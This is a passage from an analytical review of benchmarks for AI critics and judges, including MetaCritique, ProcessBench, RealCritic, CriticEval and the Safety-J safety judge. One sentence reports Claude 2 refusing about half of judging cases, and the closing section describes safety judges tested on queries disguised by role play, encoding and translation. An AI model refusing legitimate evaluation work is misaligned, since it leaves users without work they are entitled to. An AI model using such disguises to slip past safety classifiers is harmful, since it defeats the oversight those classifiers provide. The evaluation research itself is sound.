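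The pairwise test has the same limit. Its standard was again the gold F1, and nobody asked people which critique they preferred, though the paper presents it as a test of which methods choose the critiques that humans prefer.

*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, an essay on model judges, warns against letting people "rubber-stamp" lists of key points that a model has written. It suggests that people take the first step and that AI then extend their work. The students in the MetaCritique study did more than rubber-stamp, because they judged each claim separately. But they gave only yes-or-no labels, so they couldn't add a point that GPT-4 had missed or remove a duplicate.

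### Whether better scores led to better revisions

To test usefulness more directly, one experiment had GPT-4 revise each answer twice, once with each of the two model-written critiques. People and GPT-4 then compared the two revisions. The critique that a good scoring method rates higher should lead to the better revision more often. The table shows how often it did, how often the other critique did, and the number of ties.

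| Method that chose the critique | Wins–losses (ties), judged by people | Wins–losses (ties), judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique, F1 | 51–27 (22) | 48–30 (22) |
| MetaCritique, precision only | 49–29 (22) | 46–31 (23) |
| MetaCritique, recall only | 47–29 (24) | 42–32 (26) |
| MetaCritique with open models, F1 | 42–36 (22) | 40–38 (22) |
| GPT-4 compares the two critiques | 29–50 (21) | 44–33 (23) |
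| GPT-4 rates each critique | 24–47 (29) | 44–29 (27) |

When people judged, the critique with the higher F1 led to the better revision in 51 of the 78 cases that had a winner, or 65%. If the scores were useless, a gap this large would appear about one time in a hundred. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share was 62%, a gap that would appear by chance about one time in twenty. This is the best evidence that MetaCritique measures something useful, but the effect is modest. The results also can't show that F1 is better than precision alone, since the two differ by only two wins in each column. The version with open models did barely better than chance, although it had seemed far better than GPT-4's direct ratings when measured against the gold F1.

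The last two rows are puzzling. When GPT-4 compared two critiques and chose one, people preferred the revision based on the other by 50 to 29, whereas a method with no skill should win about as often as it loses. When GPT-4 judged the revisions, it preferred the one based on the chosen critique by 44 to 33. One possible reason is that GPT-4 chose critiques that asked for more detail and people found the longer revisions worse, but the paper offers no explanation. Until someone explains the result, MetaCritique's large advantage over direct comparison in the human column should be treated with caution.

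GPT-4, the reviser in this test, could also answer most of the questions correctly by itself, so it could often repair an answer even when the critique had missed the error. That would hide differences between good and bad critiques. A weaker model, or a person who doesn't know the answer, would depend more on the critique and might benefit more from a good score.

### The ranking of critics

Sun and colleagues used MetaCritique to rank four models and the human critics from the Shepherd dataset, with 100 critiques from each:

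| Critic | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 71.14 | 76.43 | 70.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.72 | 80.79 | 64.27 |
| UltraCM, an open critique model | 67.79 | 73.64 | 66.77 |
| People | 64.02 | 83.19 | 60.65 |
| SelFee | 54.22 | 69.56 | 51.05 |

Scoring each critic cost about $50, or 50 cents per critique, because GPT-4 has to examine every claim separately. Having GPT-4 write a critique cost about a tenth as much, according to GAIR's Auto-J repository.

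Auto-J came first entirely because of its recall. Its precision was more than four points below GPT-3.5's and almost seven below humans'. GPT-4 judged nearly a quarter of its claims to be false or unsupported. The researchers conclude that developers of open critique models should give more attention to factual accuracy.

The ranking of critics depends on how F1 is calculated. The F1 column is evidently an average of the scores for individual critiques, since the harmonic mean of Auto-J's average precision and recall would be 73.4 rather than 71.14. The two methods differ most for humans, whose critiques were short. A critique with three claims can easily cover none of the reference claims and score zero. Using the harmonic mean of each critic's average precision and recall would raise humans from 64.0 to 70.2, just ahead of UltraCM, and cut Auto-J's lead over humans from seven points to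 about three.

GPT-4's labelling errors are large compared with these gaps. The human critiques in the ranking appear to be the same hundred that the students labelled. The students' labels gave those critiques an average recall of 51.0 and an F1 of 58.2, so GPT-4's labels overstated recall by nearly ten points and F1 by about six. If GPT-4 inflated some critics' scores more than others', that could easily account for the 2.4 points between Auto-J and GPT-3.5. Auto-J was not among the eight models whose critiques the students labelled, so its scores have not been checked against human labels.

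The students' labels also don't show that models write better critiques than people. By those labels, human critiques had an average F1 of 58.24 and model-written ones 58.20. The human critiques covered far more of the reference per claim. Their 331 claims covered 342 reference claims, about one each, while the models' 1,620 claims covered 748, fewer than one for every two. F1 doesn't reward brevity, which may matter a good deal to someone reading the critique.

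The human critiques came from an earlier project, so the people who wrote them were not trying to match GPT-4's list of claims. A person who writes "The answer is wrong, because Nick is the one in bed" may have told the reader everything necessary, but would miss the reference claim that the model should interpret the question more carefully. The ranking shows that the human critiques covered less of what GPT-4 would have written, which doesn't establish that they were worse.

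### What the machine-written references favour

Auto-J, by contrast, was trained on GPT-4's long, merged critiques, so it probably writes at length and makes many of the same points as GPT-4. Both tendencies increase its score when recall is measured against GPT-4's critique.

In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues, who are not the team behind Auto-J, measured how much a similar overlap can distort results. They trained copies of two small models on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or LLaMA-3.3-70B, then had the same three models judge the copies. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The score was between 16% and 28% in four of the six comparisons, and close to zero in the other two, both between GPT-4o and LLaMA. The judges in that study chose the answer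 they preferred, whereas MetaCritique's coverage check tests whether particular points are present, so style should matter less in MetaCritique. But GPT-4 also chooses the points, and the coverage check can't correct for that.

Having experts write the reference critiques for the same 100 answers could settle how much this helped Auto-J. If Auto-J still came first, its training would explain little of its lead. The published software already allows this experiment. According to its PyPI download page, *Evaluate the Quality of Critique*, users can supply their own reference answer and reference critique, and can split the critique into claims themselves.

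Using GPT-4's references also limits how well the method can score a critic more capable than GPT-4. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, report that critiques by a single model such as GPT-4 often contain flaws because critique is difficult. The high ratings for GPT-4's reference critiques don't contradict this, since the MetaCritique test set contains mostly short common-sense and reading questions and no programming. On harder questions, if a more capable critic found a fault that GPT-4 had missed, the critic's recall would not improve. If it correctly stated something that GPT-4's reference answer got wrong, the checker might mark the statement as false.

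More human labels can reveal such errors, but there is a theoretical limit to how much of this labelling a model judge can save. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* considers methods that use a few human labels to correct many model judgments. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A laboratory that wants to score critics stronger than GPT-4 would therefore need either a stronger checker or a lot of human work.

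### Serious faults and trivial ones

MetaCritique gives every claim the same weight. In the bridge example, the summary's one false statement is that the closure will last six months instead of six weeks. A second critique might ignore this error and complain only that the summary omits the cost, the shopkeepers, the buses and the ferry. All four of its claims are true and they cover four of the eight reference claims, so its F1 is 0.67. The first critique, which caught the false statement but gave the wrong cost, has an F1 of 0.62. Someone correcting the summary would surely find the first critique more useful, because a reader who believed the summary would expect the bridge to stay closed for months.

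Weights would help if a model could assign them well. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that write research summaries, has a model judge how important each key point is, and reports that these judgments agree strongly with people's. The model was less accurate at identifying essential sources, and most of its errors were sources that people considered essential and it did not. Someone would therefore have to check a model's weights too. For critiques, an easier improvement would be to report the verdict separately, so that when a critique calls a wrong answer right, minor true claims don't obscure the mistake.

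Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared several ways of having a model decide whether a reference fully supported an answer. On questions with more than one correct answer, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of incomplete answers as incomplete when it split the answer into claims, as MetaCritique does for precision. It recognized 87% when it split the reference instead, as MetaCritique does for recall. Splitting the answer worked well on common misconceptions, where the model had to spot a false statement. These results support measuring precision and recall separately, since a critique can make false claims or leave points out.

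But Zhang had made the incomplete answers by keeping only half of each reference, so the labels were based on a strict standard of completeness. Judges that split the answer did worse on these labels than judges with a general rubric. They did better on 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand using a looser standard. Which method did better therefore depended on how strictly the labeller defined completeness. MetaCritique's recall is based on the assumption that a good critique contains everything in GPT-4's, so a reader who wants only the two most serious faults would need a different measure.

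### Tasks with no complete list of points

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, where many different suggestions may be valid and one reference critique can't include them all. Two editors could give equally good advice on a short story but make almost none of the same points. If one editor's comments were the reference, the other's recall would be close to zero.

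The problem extends to some less literary work. A critic of the five-day trip to France might suggest fewer trains or a day in Lyon, while GPT-4's reference might suggest a budget and quieter sights. Precision is still useful for such tasks, since a critic that says a recipe lacks cooking times is wrong if the recipe gives them, whatever else the critic might have suggested. But precision becomes uncertain for suggestions, because "the plan should include Lyon" isn't true or false in the way that "the plan omits the fifth day" is.

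This also limits what the ranking can show about Auto-J. The test covered question answering, reasoning, entailment and summarization, tasks where a reference critique comes closest to being complete. It left out functional writing and general communication, the two groups in which people had preferred Auto-J's critiques to GPT-4's.

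## Other ways to test critics and evaluators

MetaCritique compares a critique with one that GPT-4 wrote. Other tests compare a critic's or judge's output with an answer key, experts' labels or the verdict of a panel of models. They differ in what they accept as evidence:

| Evidence of quality | What the test needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of debating models reaches the same verdict | Several strong models, and people for disputed cases | Errors the models share |
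| The critic flags wrong answers | An answer key | False reasons behind correct verdicts |
| The critic finds the first faulty step | Experts to label every solution | False explanations, and anything after the first fault |
| The answer is right after correction | An answer key | Whether the critique helped |
| A person or model rates the critique highly | Good reference critiques, usually with human work | Faults absent from the reference |

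### Agreement with a panel of models

Chern and colleagues designed ScaleEval to test judges on new tasks for which no human labels exist. Three models, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, receive a question, two answers and a criterion such as helpfulness. Each first chooses the better answer, or neither, and gives its reasons in under 150 words. In later rounds, each model reads the others' reasons and keeps or changes its verdict. If they still disagree after the last round, a person reads their assessments and decides. The final verdicts serve as the answer key for testing other judges.

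As a check on the key, students at Carnegie Mellon with relevant expertise compared answers from three chatbots in brainstorming, coding, mathematics and writing. Averaged over the 12 combinations of subject and chatbot pair, the debate's verdict matched the students' in 76% of cases, GPT-4-Turbo's alone in 65%, and that of each of the other two debaters in 46%. The debate's lead over GPT-4-Turbo was about 16 points in mathematics and 8 in brainstorming and writing.

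Some of that lead may come from the person who settles disputes. Chern and colleagues don't report how many cases this person decided, so readers can't tell how much the discussion itself contributed.

The larger risk is shared error. The researchers used the debate's verdicts to grade several judges, but three of those judges had taken part in the debate. Four combinations of subject and criterion appear in both experiments for the same pair of chatbots, which allows a rough comparison:

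| Judge | Agreement with the students | Agreement with the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 65% | 76% |
| Claude 2 | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 56% |

All three judges agreed with the debate more than with the students, by 11 to 18 points. If the debate's mistakes were unrelated to the judges' own, they should have lowered the judges' scores. The debaters probably introduced some of their own errors into the answer key, so judges who made the same errors were marked correct. GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the two chatbots being compared, had also debated the merits of its own answers.

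Auto-J averaged 62% agreement with the debate's verdicts across all 14 combinations in the second experiment, about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo (63%) and Claude 2 (61%) but behind GPT-4-Turbo (78%). The comparison may understate Auto-J's performance, because the other three models helped produce those verdicts and Auto-J did not. Auto-J did worst in mathematics, where it matched the debate in 35% of cases for helpfulness and 45% for reasoning.

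Chern and colleagues also tested whether judges used the stated criteria at all by giving them a gibberish version. GPT-4-Turbo still agreed with the debate's result in 62% of cases, compared with 77% under the normal criteria. It evidently applied a standard of its own and could judge fairly well without the stated one. Claude 2's agreement fell from 56% to 27%, partly because it refused to judge about half of the cases.

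### Flagging wrong answers

A researcher can test a critic without a panel if the questions have known answers. For *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) collected about 3,800 answers from eight models to questions in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, coding and tasks such as counting objects. A critic reads each answer and decides whether it is correct. Its score is the F1 for wrong answers, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that the critic flags).

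GPT-4 scored 86.0 with a few worked examples in its prompt and 78.8 when it had no examples and analysed each answer first. Auto-J scored 65.3. Its base model, LLaMA-2-13B-chat, scored 42.9 when it wrote an analysis and 58.4 when it gave only a verdict. Random guessing would score 50.8.

Auto-J's lead over guessing is hard to interpret. Because 51.6% of the answers are wrong, a critic that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.516 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 68.1, which is higher than Auto-J's. Auto-J may still have real skill, because a critic that flags only half of the answers can't reach 65 by luck, but the score partly reflects how many answers a critic flags. Vicuna-13B's F1 dropped from 41.0 to 11.8 when it wrote an analysis before its verdict, as the share of answers it flagged fell from 22% to under 5%. Small models also improved on the benchmark quite quickly, and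 by October 2024 Lan and colleagues had a critic with 7 billion parameters that scored 75.7.

A critic can also flag a wrong answer for a false reason. Suppose three pens cost £2 and the question is how much 12 pens cost. A model answers, "12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 6, so they cost £6." The critic replies, "Incorrect. 12 ÷ 3 is 5, so they cost £10." The critic gets full credit on CriticBench because the answer is wrong. But it rejected the correct division and missed the faulty multiplication, so anyone who follows its advice will replace £6 with £10, when the correct answer is £8.

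Models often judge a solution correctly but critique it poorly. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, critique solutions to 100 competition problems with CriticBench's prompts. Graduate students in science and engineering then examined the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but nearly a third of those correct verdicts (26.0% of all cases) came with a poor critique, which missed the real error or reported a fault in a sound solution.

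The same study lists 14.6% of critiques as good despite a wrong verdict, which is probably too high. When a critic approved a wrong solution, the students only had to decide whether the critique contradicted its own verdict, so a consistent critique would have passed even if it was entirely wrong. The safer figure is the 55.3% of critiques with both a right verdict and a sound analysis.

### Finding the first faulty step

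A critic is less likely to succeed by guessing if it must also find the error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests critics on 3,400 step-by-step solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. The critic must identify the first faulty step or declare the whole solution correct.

One problem is to find the number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at cos(−28°). Its next step, that cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, is true but builds on the earlier error. Experts could argue at length about whether such a step counts as an error, so the test considers only the first error.

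Labeling the solutions took a lot of work. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise examined each one, and the team brought in up to two more when they disagreed. Even with reference solutions, the annotators disagreed so often that the team discarded about 30% of the solutions they examined. The hardest cases were probably overrepresented among the discarded solutions, which would make the finished test easier than the material it came from.

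The labels also showed that, on the hardest problems, checking the final answer against a key is a poor test of the reasoning. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 3.5% of solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step. The share was 18.8% in the harder MATH set, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH.

A critic's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a critic that objects to everything scores zero. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 over the four sets. Two models trained to reason at length scored higher, with the open QwQ-32B-Preview averaging 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o scored only 51.4, while o1-mini scored 87.2.

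Researchers still use ProcessBench to test process reward models, which give each step of a solution a numerical score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the best model it compared was trained with large-scale step labelling, and that a model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

ProcessBench checks whether a critic identifies the incorrect step, but not whether its explanation is correct. It would catch the critic in the pens example, which marked the division as wrong, but not a critic that marked the multiplication as wrong and claimed that 4 × 2 is 10.

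GAIR built a related evaluator, ReasonEval, which gives scores and no written critique. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained it on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in GPT-4's solutions. For each step, it estimates the probability of three labels: positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) and negative (wrong). Two scores follow:

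validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

A solution's validity is the lowest validity of any step, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy of any step. Suppose the first step restates the question and gets probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, in that order. The second contains a mistake and gets 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. The steps have validities of 0.95 and 0.30 and redundancies of 0.85 and 0.10, so the solution scores 0.30 for validity and 0.85 for redundancy. Taking the minimum makes sense for validity because one false step can ruin a proof.

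The researchers tested validity on 159 solutions that all reached the right answer, though 83 had a faulty step. The best version of ReasonEval, with 34 billion parameters, had an F1 of 79.6 for picking out the faulty solutions and 77.5 for locating the faulty steps, compared with 73.2 and 61.0 for GPT-4. Redundancy was much harder to detect. On a test where half of the solutions had a redundant step, no version of ReasonEval scored above 61.6 at picking out those solutions, and GPT-4 scored 57.1. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) suggests this is because annotators find it harder to define necessity consistently than correctness.

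Xia and colleagues then used ReasonEval to estimate how often models reach right answers through faulty steps. A 7-billion-parameter version of WizardMath solved 31.0% of MATH problems and an older 70-billion-parameter version solved 18.7%, but the share of right answers with a faulty step was nearly the same, at 16.7% and 16.5%. For two other models, human checks gave figures of 29.2% and 28.3% for this share, close to ReasonEval's 29.8% and 31.3%. The researchers had used those checks to help choose the cut-off for a faulty step, which makes the agreement less impressive.

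### Correcting the answer

Tang and colleagues built RealCritic to judge critiques by whether they lead to better answers. A model receives a question and a solution, critiques the solution step by step until it finds an error, and then writes a corrected version. Its score is the share of final answers that are right. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions in mathematics, science and other subjects. About half are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. In a separate test, each model critiqued and corrected its own solutions.

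| Model | Solving the problem directly | Correcting other models' solutions | Correcting its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9% | 61.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6% | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% | 61.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 55.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% | 54.1% |

Every model scored above 50% when it corrected other models' solutions, but four of the six would have scored higher by solving the problems themselves, partly because they changed correct answers to wrong ones. The total score doesn't show this, because a model that fixes 15 of 100 answers and ruins 10 scores the same as one that fixes 5 and ruins none. When Tang and colleagues gave three of the models only wrong solutions, the models corrected between 37.5% and 41.5% of them, and fewer than 20% on Olympiad problems.

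Only o1-mini improved its own solutions, and Tang and colleagues take this as evidence of a strong ability to correct itself. The scores on individual datasets make that doubtful. On its first attempt, o1-mini solved only 20.1% of College Math and 68.1% of ARC, a set of science questions, while every other model solved at least 40% and 86% respectively. After self-critique, it solved 44.1% and 87.5%, about the same as the others. It may only have repaired a fault in the format of its first answers. Without those two datasets, its average score fell by 2.9 points.

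A good correction also doesn't prove that the critique was good. A strong model could write the false remark about 12 ÷ 3 and then work out the right price anyway. To catch this shortcut, Tang and colleagues had another model check for outputs that solved the problem first or didn't address the faults named in the critique. Human reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled outputs followed the required procedure, so the team left the check out of the standard evaluation. But a model can follow the procedure, writing the critique before the correction, without basing the correction on the critique.

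Lin and colleagues report that GPT-4 raised the share of correct answers in CriticBench from 48.4% to 70.0% by critiquing and correcting them. GPT-4's own ability to answer the questions could account for the whole gain, since it got 74.3% right when it answered them by itself.

As in MetaCritique's revision test, a weaker reviser would give clearer evidence, particularly if it also revised each answer without a critique.

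### Rating the critique itself

Summaries, translations and chat replies have no single right answer, so testing a model that critiques them usually means rating its critiques. *CriticEval* covers nine tasks, some of this kind and others in mathematics and code. GPT-4-turbo drafted reference critiques and human experts revised them. GPT-4 then rated each model's critiques from 1 to 10, with the revised reference set at 8. GPT-4-turbo's own critiques of single answers averaged 7.84, compared with 6.03 for InternLM2-20B, 5.21 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 3.70 for LLaMA-2-13B-chat.

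The human revisions seem to have been worth the effort. GPT-4's ratings agreed closely with people's when it had the references, but much less without them, and critiques with higher ratings led to better corrections. But GPT-4-turbo drafted the references, so its near-perfect match with the reference standard may partly reflect phrasing and choice of points that survived the revision.

*CriticEval* also tests whether models can recognize a good critique. Three experts rated critiques by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Auto-J and UltraCM, and other models then rated the same critiques using the references. GPT-4-turbo's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the experts'. InternLM2-20B wrote better critiques than GPT-3.5-turbo, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.04, so a model that can write useful critiques can't necessarily grade them.

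Some researchers have since taken the reference points from people. In *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 turns human feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist and matches each item with at most one claim in a critique. The score is

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of items on the checklist. Suppose the checklist has four items and a critique makes four claims, two of which match perfectly. Its F1 is 4/8, or 0.50. If the critic restates its points in four more claims, M stays at 2 and F1 falls to 4/12, or 0.33. MetaCritique has no such penalty for true restatements.

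*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also measures precision and recall against human critiques, but its prompt has the model count the matches and do the division itself, to four decimal places. A program would do the division more reliably.

Measuring how closely the wording of a critique resembles that of a human one takes less work, but the result depends on the measure. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* applied four similarity measures to critiques of photographs by nine models. Every model resembled the human critics more than they resembled one another on SBERT cosine and BLEURT, but no model did on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. A researcher who had used only the first two measures could have concluded that models critique photographs as well as people do, but the paper treats this apparent success as an artefact of measurement.

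### Criticism without a request

All of these tests prompt the model to look for faults or grade something. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure whether models object on their own when a user's request contains an error. *MMPCBench* gives flawed inputs to models that handle images as well as text, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models carried on with the task without any criticism in about two-thirds of cases. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models did better than the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

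*RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice false premises in requests for recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 60.0% of them, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0%. When these models objected, they scored between 0.89 and 0.92 out of 1 for locating the faulty premise. A model that does well when told to find an error may therefore leave many errors unmentioned in ordinary use.

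## Training evaluators on scores of their critiques

A method for scoring critiques can also help train the critic. Liu and colleagues tried this with Safety-J, an open judge with 7 billion parameters. It takes a user's message and a chatbot's reply in Chinese or English, labels the reply safe or unsafe, and explains the label. They scored each version's critiques by splitting them into claims, as in MetaCritique, and trained the next version to prefer critiques from the higher-scoring version.

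### Labels from people, reasons from models

Safety-J was trained on 19,030 exchanges, each a message and a reply. Of these, 7,667 came from BeaverTails, an English safety dataset, and 5,000 from CValues, a Chinese one. Another 2,000, half in each language, came from general instruction data, so that the training data would also include ordinary requests. Public datasets had little on sensitive subjects such as politics, so the team had ChatGPT and Alibaba's Qwen write the other 4,363 exchanges in Chinese, based on a collection of rules. One rule prohibits using religion to endanger national security or split the country, so Safety-J's standard of safety partly follows Chinese law.

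Three experts assigned or checked the labels. They disagreed on about 13% of the exchanges and settled those by majority vote. Writing critiques by hand would have taken far longer, so Meta's Llama3-70B wrote the English ones and Qwen-72B-Chat wrote the Chinese ones. Both models received the label and instructions to make their analysis agree with it. People then reviewed the critiques, and the team removed the roughly 3% that contradicted the label or broke the required format.

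A model told that a reply is unsafe will name something unsafe in it, whether or not the experts saw the same danger. The paper doesn't report how many of the model's reasons were true.

The models wrote two sets of critiques, the first without an example to follow. For the second, the team asked for as much detail as possible and showed the models an expert's analysis of one exchange, in which a chatbot told a user that it was fine to store a large quantity of fireworks at home and recommended following safety regulations. The expert objected that storing so many could be illegal and was dangerous in any case. The team trained InternLM2-7B-Chat, an open bilingual model, on the first set to produce Safety-J's first version and on the second set to produce its second.

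### From the second version to the fifth

The later versions came from a repeated procedure:

1. Two versions of Safety-J write critiques for the training exchanges.
2. Both also write critiques for a separate validation set of 300 exchanges, for which experts have written reference critiques. Qwen-72B-Chat scores these for precision, recall and F1.
3. The version with the better score supplies the chosen critique in every training pair, and the other version supplies the rejected one.
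4. DPO trains the better version on these pairs, which produces a new version.
5. The two best versions so far write the next round of critiques.

Starting from the first two versions, three rounds led to the fifth.

Step 3 compares whole versions of the model, and that single comparison on 300 exchanges decides which critique counts as better in every training pair. If the higher-scoring version writes the better critique 60% of the time, 40% of the pairs teach the judge to prefer the worse one. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) distinguishes between testing an evaluator on individual outputs and testing it on whole systems, and points out that DPO learns from the difference between two individual outputs. Safety-J's pairs only reflect which version of the model did better overall.

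Choosing critique by critique would have been much more expensive, because experts had written reference critiques only for the validation and test exchanges.

Random mistakes in the pairs partly cancel out over thousands of examples, so DPO mainly learns whatever differs consistently between the two versions. In the first round, that difference was probably length, because the second version was trained on critiques written to be as detailed as possible.

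### Higher scores and longer critiques

The final test used 299 English and 300 Chinese exchanges, again with expert references and Qwen-72B-Chat as the scorer. ShieldLM is another open safety judge that explains its verdicts. The scores are averages over critiques.

| Critic | English precision | English recall | English F1 | Chinese precision | Chinese recall | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
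| Safety-J | 90.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 91.3 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| ShieldLM 7B | 90.5 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 92.1 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 61.3 | 67.2 | 93.4 | 69.0 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 95.8 | 58.4 | 66.9 |
| Auto-J 13B | 83.3 | 51.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 | 33.3 | 37.1 |

Safety-J's lead over ShieldLM comes entirely from recall. Its precision is slightly lower than ShieldLM's in both languages.

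Recall also rose more than precision across versions. In English, precision was already around 90% in the first version. Recall jumped between the first and second versions, then rose slowly up to the fifth, and the Chinese scores followed a similar pattern. But the second version involved no preference training and differed from the first only in the critiques it learned from, so the largest gain came from a better prompt for Llama and Qwen. The DPO rounds could add little, in part because their learning rates were 50 to 500 times lower than in the earlier training.

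The paper prints three critiques of one exchange. A user remarks, apparently sarcastically, that no black people are in jail because the police execute all of them, and the other speaker replies, "That is a genius argument." The critiques from the first, second and fifth versions are about 60, 200 and 270 words long. Liu and colleagues prefer the fifth because it explains the danger in more detail and ends by describing a safe reply. But all three take the remark literally. The fifth calls it a racist stereotype and later credits it with trying to address police brutality.

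Longer critiques tend to have higher recall, and the precision check did little to counter this. Its prompt tells Qwen to count a claim as correct if the reply mentions it, so a critic can score well by restating the reply. Suppose a reference critique makes six points. A critic that makes two true claims, each covering a different point, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33, for an F1 of 0.50. Another critic makes ten claims. Four cover different points in the reference, five are true but cover none of its points, and one is false. This critic's F1 is 0.77, although the reader has to read five times as many claims and is misled by one.

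The references may also match Safety-J's style. One of the expert critiques opens with "In analyzing B's response, we must consider". The fifth version's critique opens with "When analyzing B's response, we must consider", and the fireworks example opens with nearly the same words. If the experts followed the same pattern as the training critiques, they probably also made the same kinds of points, which would raise Safety-J's recall much as GPT-4's references may have raised Auto-J's.

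A revision test gives better evidence that the critiques improved. Qwen-14B-Chat answered 100 queries from Flames, a Chinese test set built to provoke unsafe replies, and experts judged 42 of the answers safe. The model then revised its answers using critiques. The number of safe answers rose to 61 with critiques from the first version of Safety-J, to 78 with those from the fifth, and to 51 with those from either size of ShieldLM.

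The gain of 17 answers between the two versions is too large to be due to chance. But the team didn't run the second version, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from DPO rather than the better prompt. They also didn't have the model revise its answers without a critique. Nor did they check whether the safer answers were still useful, though a model can make any answer safe by refusing.

### How accurate the labels are

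Safety-J's labels matched the human labels an average of 84.1% of the time across five test sets, the highest figure in the paper. The last column leaves out WildSafety, which the team built itself.

| Judge | BeaverTails | DiaSafety | Jade | Flames | WildSafety | Average | Average without WildSafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-J | 84.3 | 71.4 | 98.6 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 84.1 | 82.1 |
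| ShieldLM 14B | 83.7 | 71.6 | 96.6 | 63.7 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 56.1 | 97.8 | 71.6 | 80.3 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Chat | 80.4 | 54.0 | 92.7 | 53.3 | 78.5 | 71.8 | 70.1 |

For WildSafety, the researchers picked 860 queries from everyday conversations with ChatGPT, had Qwen answer them, and had two experts label the answers using a process similar to the one for the training data. Safety-J had therefore probably learned these experts' standard for what is unsafe, unlike the other judges. Without this set, its lead over ShieldLM 14B falls from 5.3 points to 3.2. Most of the remaining lead comes from Flames, where Safety-J is ahead by 10.3 points, or 31 of 300 replies. The two judges are level on DiaSafety, which consists mostly of exchanges from Reddit and supplied none of the training data.

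Training on critique scores contributed little to this accuracy. The first version, which had no preference training, already averaged 82.6%, 3.8 points above ShieldLM 14B. The next four versions raised the average by 1.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from Flames, and accuracy on BeaverTails and WildSafety did not improve.

Safety-J can also apply a rule that the user supplies, which Auto-J's input format didn't allow. In one example, a parent wants to take a ten-year-old out of school and the chatbot replies that this is okay. The relevant rule is the article in China's compulsory education law requiring parents to send children to school. On 100 such cases, Safety-J's accuracy rose from 59% without the rule to 88% with it, while ShieldLM 7B's rose from 56% to 69%. The rules came from the same collection that the team had used to generate training data, so Safety-J had trained on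 some similar material.

### Safety judges in 2026

Newer safety judges still miss many unsafe replies when a user disguises the request. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark. The team, mostly at Anhui SparkShield Intelligent Technology and iFLYTEK, wrote 538 risky queries based on an internal safety policy and disguised them in 21 ways, such as role play, encoding and translation. Four large Chinese models answered all the queries. Three other strong models labelled the answers, a fourth reviewed their disagreements, and experts checked samples.

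The table gives the judges' results on the answers to disguised queries. The last row, calculated from the label counts, shows the results a judge would get by calling every answer safe.

| Judge | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% |
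| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% |
| Always "safe" | 0% | 0% | 79.9% |

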